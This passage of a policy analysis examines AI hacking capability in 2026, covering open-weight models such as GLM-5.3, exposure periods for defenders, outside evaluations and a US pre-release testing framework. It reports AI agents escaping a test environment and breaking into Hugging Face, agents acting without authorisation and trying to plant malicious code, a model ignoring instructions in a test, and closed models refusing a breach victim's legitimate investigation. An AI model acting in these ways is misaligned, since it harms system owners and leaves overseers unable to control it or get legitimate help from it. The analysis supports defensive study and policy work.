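The most important limit of the July comparison is that it matched open models only with closed ones released up to February 2026, before the jump that led to Glasswing. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, whereas GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11. The institute warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would make the same jump. If the usual gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding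 Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. By September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, a newer open model from Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattack.

### The exposure period

The exposure period is the adaptation time minus the lead time, E = max(0, A − L). Suppose defenders need nine months to adapt.

| Period | Lead time, L | Exposure with A = 9 months |
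|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 0 to 3 months |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months |

In 2025, defenders who worked at this pace might have finished before an open model caught up. By mid-2026, they would have been late even in the best case. To avoid any exposure, they would have had to finish in four to seven months instead of nine.

The nine months are only an assumption, and the true figure varies widely. At one extreme, a maintainer repairs a flaw in two weeks and users install the repair within the customary 45 days, so adaptation takes about two months and there is no exposure. But the 45 days are a courtesy to users, and many may take longer to install the repair.

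Anthropic's counts show how slowly many flaws are repaired. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 repairs known in November were for flaws in those reports, about 60% of the reported flaws had no known repair. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without an outside check. If one in ten was wrong, more than half of the real flaws still had no known repair almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If defenders had a head start of four months, these flaws had already been exposed for almost three months. If the head start was seven months, exposure was about to begin.

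This calculation covers only the time taken to write repairs, since Anthropic's dashboard does not track whether users install them. Installation could add a few days for a browser that updates itself and far longer for a factory or power station. *AI Attacks on OT*, by the industrial consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that industrial operators cannot install repairs within three days and should disconnect equipment from the internet where they can. Measures like this shorten A without a repair. Anthropic likewise recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough records of network activity.

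### Who was left out, and what attackers could learn

Most organisations that might be attacked had no access to Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies, which is broadly accurate but slightly understates the first group. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented. It then added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements.

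The newcomers had lost about two months. Getting access late has the same effect as recognising a danger late, so if they also needed nine months and could not start without the model, they would be exposed for four to seven months instead of two to five. They could have reduced the loss by starting with weaker models on general sale.

After the expansion, only about 200 organisations had access, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools. In October it opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals, with three levels of access.

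One justification for favouring large organisations is that when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a village school outside Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the newer partners could affect over 100 million people. But organisations that rely on custom software, or on old equipment that no longer receives updates, do not benefit from these repairs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large proportion that do not. Starting with the best-defended companies could widen this divide, at least for the first few months.

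The backlog of unrepaired flaws is itself a danger. VulnCheck warned in June that other people, including attackers, might find the same flaws before Anthropic reported them. Honest researchers have done so. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic's report arrived. The flaws would exist even if nobody had looked for them, but finding them protects people only once someone repairs them.

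When an open-source project publishes a repair, it also puts people who have not yet updated at greater risk, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Keeping the written description secret for another 45 days does not prevent this. An attacker still has to turn the known flaw into an exploit, but that is the task at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of earlier models. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view that attackers already begin using a newly discovered flaw within days, and that AI could reduce this to hours.

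Each repair therefore starts a race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and users installing the repair, and Glasswing was meant to produce thousands of repairs. Browsers and phones that update automatically will usually be fixed in time, but hospitals that must test each update first may not be. This danger is a strong reason to speed up installation but a weak reason to hold back repairs, because an attacker with a good enough model may find the flaws without them.

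### The next ability to prepare for

By December 2026 the closed models had improved. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Earlier simulations contained a weak path for the models to find, but this one had none that its builders knew of, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

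| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

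The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results indicate what a member of the public could do with an equally capable open model, not with OpenAI's service. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also cautions that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

The lack of defenders may matter most. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but scored 52% at evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Defenders who watch their networks closely may therefore still detect such a model, though neither test shows how often.

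OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with the rating for both models. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

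GPT-6 Astra had this ability in September. If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, an open model will have it between January and April 2027. Defenders who needed nine months and started in September would finish in June 2027, after two to five months of exposure. Those who waited for the institute's report in December would finish in September 2027, after five to eight months of exposure.

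## GLM-5.3 in 2026: advanced hacking ability that anyone can download

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start that would last until an open model matched Claude Mythos Preview. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, then published them. Government institutes, a security company and Anthropic have since tested GLM-5.3. Their scores agree fairly well, but none of the tests measured how much damage the release has done.

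### Three open models in one summer

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. A day earlier, the US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Programmers who had lost access could turn to GLM-5.2, which performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.8 for as little as a quarter of the price.

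The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency NIST, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model at the time of its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI combines several tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points higher solves about 91% of them.

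GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks on known flaws, in ten tasks that didn't mention such a purpose. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so it treats these results as the least help a misuser could get.

On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, overtook Z.ai by releasing Kimi K3, and it planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint tests of the model. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network where GLM-5.2 had stalled after about 11 of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so the open model was about three months behind. By then the two best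 closed models were much more reliable, succeeding in six and seven attempts out of ten.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a flawed copy of V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs, and the fix for the flaw. It then has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws and awards credit for 16 abilities, the most serious of which is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 did not demonstrate the most serious ability on any flaw, whereas the best closed models demonstrated it on an average of 20.

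### A better hacker than Z.ai had planned

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, attributes every improvement to post-training, in which an already trained model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the practice tasks. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempts.

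| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's best model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | Find a known flaw in a program's code and confirm it | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | Turn a known flaw in V8 into an attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (869 tasks) | Build a working attack within six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

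These are Z.ai's own figures. Z.ai calls the Anthropic model Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen of Reuters call it Mythos 5, which is the same model without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 depends on how it compares with the open models people already had, and it improved on them much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Its score for finding flaws was only 7 points higher than GLM-5.2's, while its score on ExploitBench more than doubled and the number of attacks it built in ExploitGym more than tripled. Kimi K3, the strongest open rival in the British and American tests, had scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and built 70 attacks in ExploitGym. The comparison with closed models looks fairly reassuring, since attackers need exploits more than defenders do, and GLM-5.3 was well behind its closed rivals at exploiting flaws but slightly better at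 finding them.

Z.ai's claim that this ability was "emergent" and developed faster than the company expected is only partly true. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately let the model practise hacking in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives a more precise account, in which Z.ai intended the improvement in finding flaws but not the size of the improvement in exploiting them.

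Tests of an open model as published can miss what it could do after more training. In July, CAISI correctly measured what GLM-5.2 could do as published, but the same base model could do much more after two more months of Z.ai's work. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another team with enough computing power and skill could have given it similar training and told nobody. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss before releasing it to look for this kind of hidden potential. When CAISI made its assessment, Z.ai had not yet published any results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards.

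### The two-week delay

Z.ai said when it announced GLM-5.3 that it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security checks and work on the safeguards. Until then, only selected partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights.

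Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and set up systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Only the trained refusals would be included in the published weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

The company published anyway, arguing that attackers can study open-source software freely, so its maintainers should have equally open tools. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. It objected to a few developers of closed models deciding who gets advanced defensive tools, and wanted small security teams to have them too. This is a fair criticism of Project Glasswing, which left out most organisations.

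Two weeks is short compared with the time defenders need. It adds half a month to the lead time, L, so defenders who need nine months to adapt would be exposed for half a month less. A browser maker could release a few urgent fixes in that time, but a hospital or a power company could do very little. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, a far weaker model, in full.

The delay was also good advertising for Z.ai, which sells access to its models, because it suggested that the model was almost too capable to publish. Critics had complained about the same tactic from OpenAI in 2019. Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion when it sold shares in January to $65 billion in mid-July. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that the shares closed 3.6% lower on the day of the announcement.

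By the end of August the weights were available on Hugging Face, which later counted about 410,000 downloads in a month. Far fewer people can run GLM-5.3 than can download it, because its 753 billion weights take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each. Running it requires a group of specialised processors, which most individuals would have to rent. Users have published 37 compressed versions that need less memory, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights.

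### What outside testers found

A Chinese developer, an American agency and a Japanese agency all ran ExploitBench on the same two models, which allows a rare comparison. The Japanese figures and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report on the Japanese evaluation.

| Tester | Attempts at each task with GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
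|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Three, with the results combined | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | Three, with the best one counted | 21.4% | About 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | One | 21.0% | 52.1% |

The three testers have different interests, but all of them found that the score more than doubled between June and August, so that increase is well established. Z.ai wants customers to think its model is strong. The Japanese institute has no model to sell. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, which might tempt it to belittle a Chinese model or exaggerate the threat from one. It gave GLM-5.3 the highest score of the three testers, partly because it counted the best of three attempts.

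The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The testers found from the records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's reasoning and ran both models again, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. They could not tell which setting had made the difference. A low score for an open model may therefore reflect the tester's software rather than the model's ability, and an attacker can keep adjusting the settings until the model works.

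After the change, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of the test's five levels on eight flaws, and on seven of those it could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 had reached the highest level on none and Claude Opus 4.8 on one, although the institute did not rerun the Claude model with new settings. The run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw.

On 2 October the same institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It based this assessment on GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 more than a month earlier. It corrected the assessment on 30 October. Even with careful work, the institute took about two months to describe a model that anyone could already download, which shows how easily the recognition delay, D, can use up a lead of four to seven months.

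Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, and that it could also help defenders.

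Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion because it sells closed models and had justified Project Glasswing by predicting that others would soon have the same ability. But its scores for GLM-5.3's exploits are consistent with those of testers who had nothing to gain from them. By Anthropic's count, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after the April announcement.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind. On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at browser exploits and weaker at other kinds of hacking. In that case, Glasswing's head start ended sooner for browser makers than for other defenders.

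Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out an entire attack, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, a model has to find a way into a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on each other, and recover when something fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once. It moved between machines, operated remote desktops, and repaired its own programs when they broke. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks.

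The model completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and never completed the other ten. A single success doesn't show that it can complete a scenario reliably, but an attacker may need only one and can keep trying with a private copy.

### Memorised answers and real browsers

Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that had been deliberately inserted into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which made the altered parts easier to notice. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. This problem affects the whole field, since closed models also use memorised code.

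The finding weakens the evidence from tests based on well-known software. ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even finished attacks. The Japanese institute adds that the test runs V8 by itself. A real browser surrounds V8 with more barriers, so an attack that takes over V8 does not necessarily take over the computer.

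A later experiment answers much of this objection. It concerns the patch gap, the time between a repair's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser. The model worked out which flaws the repairs fixed and built attacks that compromised six recent versions of Firefox. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. The computing cost about $1,000.

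Memorization is a less likely explanation here because the repairs were recent and the software was a complete browser with about 200 million users. The experiment also confirms that repairs from efforts like Glasswing give attackers clues. Since August, attackers have been able to follow up those clues with a model that no company can monitor. Software makers can reduce this danger without restricting any model by delivering each update as soon as they publish the corrected code.

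### How an open model helped Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that open models are useful for defense comes from a July 2026 attack by a closed model. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of attack-building tasks that Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3, when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to help them investigate the attack. The leading American models refused because their safeguards treated questions about the attack as requests to help with one, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Axios reports that it used the model to investigate the breach, while Baptista and Chen write that it used the model to defend itself. The evidence that GLM-5.2 helped people understand the intrusion is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stopped the intrusion.

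Keeping a model's weights private did not prevent this attack. A closed service lets the developer control what its customers do, but OpenAI's customers were not involved. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and they escaped from a test meant to measure how dangerous they were. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed similar escapes that summer. A fair estimate of the harm that open release adds has to count incidents like these among the risks of closed models.

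The incident also shows that filters can block legitimate users when they urgently need help. Developers could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic began to do more widely in October. But the victim of a break-in may not have applied and can't wait for a developer to check its credentials, whereas it can immediately use a model on its own computers.

Supporters of open release can reasonably cite the episode, but it is a stronger argument for publishing GLM-5.2 than for publishing GLM-5.3. Hugging Face needed a model that would read evidence of an attack and explain it. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, although it could not build the most serious kind of exploit in any of the Japanese institute's 41 tasks. Nothing known about the incident suggests that a model better at writing exploits would have helped. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it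 had a reason to publicise the story, but the refusals it described match other defenders' experience.

### Z.ai's search for flaws

Z.ai also worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, using its models to look for flaws in widely used software. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the affected products included Android, Windows and macOS. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

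Accounts differ on how serious these flaws are. SC Media reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. The difference matters because a maintainer with limited time may safely leave a medium flaw until later. Z.ai's total counts flaws found and, as with Glasswing, finding them protects people only to the extent that somebody repairs them.

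On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a website for disclosing what it had found and launched OpenVuln, a service that scans a project's code with GLM-5.3. It also started Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. Wagner called the plan "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics". Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai treats openness as an advantage for defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small program can use GLM-5.3 without applying to anyone, and can keep unpublished code private by running the model on rented machines.

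GLM-5.3 is also cheaper, at $0.68 per task compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5 on a set of economically useful tasks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, although Claude scored slightly higher. Low prices help attackers as well as defenders, but defenders have more code to search, because a software company has to check all its products and an attacker needs only one flaw in one of them.

### The public dispute

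Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with nearly the best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai for customers and charges for access to its strongest models. Its own agents had also broken into Hugging Face weeks before, which made it an awkward source for a warning about other companies' models. Brockman could still be right, but he did not specify which attacks would become more common or how soon, so his warning will be hard to check later.

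Anthropic's warning is easier to test because the company names the ability that makes the model dangerous and publishes measurements of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also urged caution about open release. Like OpenAI, the company has a commercial interest in closed models, and customers who fear GLM-5.3 may pay for Claude instead.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, is on the other side. He argues that such models strengthen security, and the best example supporting his argument came from Hugging Face in July. But the open letter he promoted that month came before GLM-5.3, so it could not address an open model that builds browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview.

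As evidence that the alarm may be exaggerated, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in the 41 ExploitBench tasks. This was a reasonable argument in August, but the Japanese results have since shown that GLM-5.3 could run code of its choice in seven of the same tasks. The article was right about Kimi K3, but that result did not reliably indicate what another open model, released a few weeks later, could do.

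Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It says governments should put less effort into export bans and mandatory safeguards, and prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This argument resembles Toner's case for adaptation, but it underestimates what a delay can achieve. A model of GLM-5.3's size does not yet run on an ordinary desktop, and people can use every month before it does to install security fixes.

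In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe agrees with Brockman that defenders should worry about open models, but for a different reason. No single task, such as writing exploits, holds back most criminal groups. A private assistant could help them with many tasks, and Saxe expects it to let one person manage a team of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in. If this is right, tests such as ExploitBench measure too narrow a skill, and the decisive release may have been GLM-5.2 in June, which worried company leaders less. Talos's logs of real criminals give this view some support, since they show people using AI throughout their work.

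### Attacks linked to GLM-5.3

By November 2026 investigators had attributed some attacks to GLM-5.3, so the danger is no longer confined to laboratory tests. These attributions don't show how much harm the release caused, because that depends on what the attackers would have done without it. Those who used GLM-5.3 to write ordinary phishing messages or simple scripts could have used Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or a closed service instead, but no other open model was as good at turning a newly published security fix into a working browser attack.

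In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers cannot have used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because its weights were not yet public.

The Japanese institute also notes reports that attackers installed open models on hijacked cloud systems, though 日本時事新聞 does not name the models. This removes the main practical obstacle to using a model as large as GLM-5.3, because the victim pays for the hardware. It may also leave better evidence than a private computer would. A cloud customer can notice an unexpected bill or a 750-gigabyte file, and investigators who reach the machine before it is erased can see which model the attackers ran and what they asked it to do.

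## The US testing framework of 2026: oversight that exempts open models

Z.ai decided for itself when GLM-5.3 was safe enough to publish. That summer the US government arranged to test the most capable American models before release. Its testing framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, even though, unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn once published.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the test results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Through the framework, developers can ask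 whether a model qualifies and give officials access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or publishing a model. It also does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption for open models came only with the framework in August. The tests cover only hacking, so a model could help someone make a biological virus and still not qualify under them.

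Other parts of the order should shorten adaptation time, whichever model an attacker uses. The Treasury was to form a clearing house to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

### Two closed models switched off in June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much harsher step. It told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

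The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few known, minor flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. This is the account of a company that wanted access restored, but it made a fair point about the standard for a recall. No developer can yet stop every such trick, so a government that recalled models for narrow gaps in their safeguards would have to recall all of them.

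In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic agreed to show future models to federal officials before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is.

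A letter that Anthropic received from Washington on 12 June led to the removal of two models worldwide within hours. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days later. (DeepLearning.AI's article on GLM-5.2 incorrectly puts the restriction one day before that release.) US officials could not have had GLM-5.2 removed this way, and its users can strip out its refusals. Officials had more reason to worry about Fable 5 because it was more capable, but they acted against it despite its strong safeguards partly because they were able to.

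### What the August framework covers

On 4 August officials presented the framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They did not publish it, so the public knows it only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials asked for models that are nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and the developer's own employees have limited access to them.

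POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) refers specifically to open models made by US companies. The other accounts do not mention nationality. The difference has little practical effect, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer its model for testing by an American intelligence agency.

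Ramkumar expects the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the strongest models. Industry executives told him that skipping the review would be risky even though it is voluntary, and what happened to Anthropic in June makes that easy to believe.

The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

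The secrecy has drawn more criticism than the exemption. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify its tests, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

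Some developers of open models are unhappy too, although the exemption spares them a review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) found that these developers fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

### Why officials left open models out

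The White House had not explained the exemption when Tech Brew covered it. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to giving an official reason at a security conference on the day of the meeting. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted American open models to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth" and said regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. The administration has also cited the usual benefits for cost, research and privacy.

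Competition with China is the strongest part of this case. Most governments, universities and small companies can't afford to train a leading model and will build on an open one. An article in Just Security argues that if American developers stopped releasing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones and China's progress would probably not slow. This is a reason not to ban open releases, but a 30-day test would only delay them by a month, and only for an American developer's most capable models.

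The industry's open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the same gap. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among its first signatories, and the list later grew to more than 200 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give start-ups more access to computing. They also praise rigorous evaluation and deliberate attempts to break models, so a signatory could support testing open models before release without contradicting the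 letter.

The letter was part of a wider campaign. Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models, which they said were copied from American models by training on those models' answers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia met Trump and two cabinet secretaries in the week before the framework appeared. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the campaign was right to oppose a ban but "overshot its mark" by winning an exemption from safety review. The timing is consistent with lobbying having caused the exemption but does not prove it.

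### The case for testing them before release

Nobody can recall an open model once it is published, so testing it afterward comes too late to stop misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so the same checkpoint would not protect equally against both. But that difference is a reason to check open models earlier and more thoroughly.

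MacCarthy gives an example of how oddly the line falls. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, broke into another company's systems during a test after an outside testing firm misconfigured the environment. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework, the decision to publish would free the newer model from review. (Ramkumar's sources doubted that Meta's models were advanced enough to need one anyway.)

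Supporters of the exemption reply that a review would be pointless, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after the government has approved them. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models as well. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can notice and respond. A stronger answer is that the order calls for tests of what a model can do, and removing a model's refusals does not make it less capable. The government could test an open model with its refusals removed and after further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

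Closed models need the review too. On the day of the White House meeting, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project.

The exemption made little difference to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The review is voluntary and gives nobody the power to block a release, and the strongest open models of 2026 came from Chinese companies that would not have taken part. The exemption will matter more if American developers start publishing the world's best open models, as the administration wants. If officials could test an open model for 30 days and the developer waited, the lead time would grow by about a month. Defenders who need nine months and have a lead of four to seven would then be exposed for one to four months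 instead of two to five. The government would also learn of the danger before the public did.

### Other laws and their reach

The government has other tools, in force or under discussion. A US law can apply to an American developer before it publishes a model, but once a developer in Beijing has released a model online, the law can apply only to the people and companies that handle copies.

| Tool | Status | Reach over a model already published abroad |
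|---|---|---|
| Senate draft on unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no public text | At most, American hosts and users |
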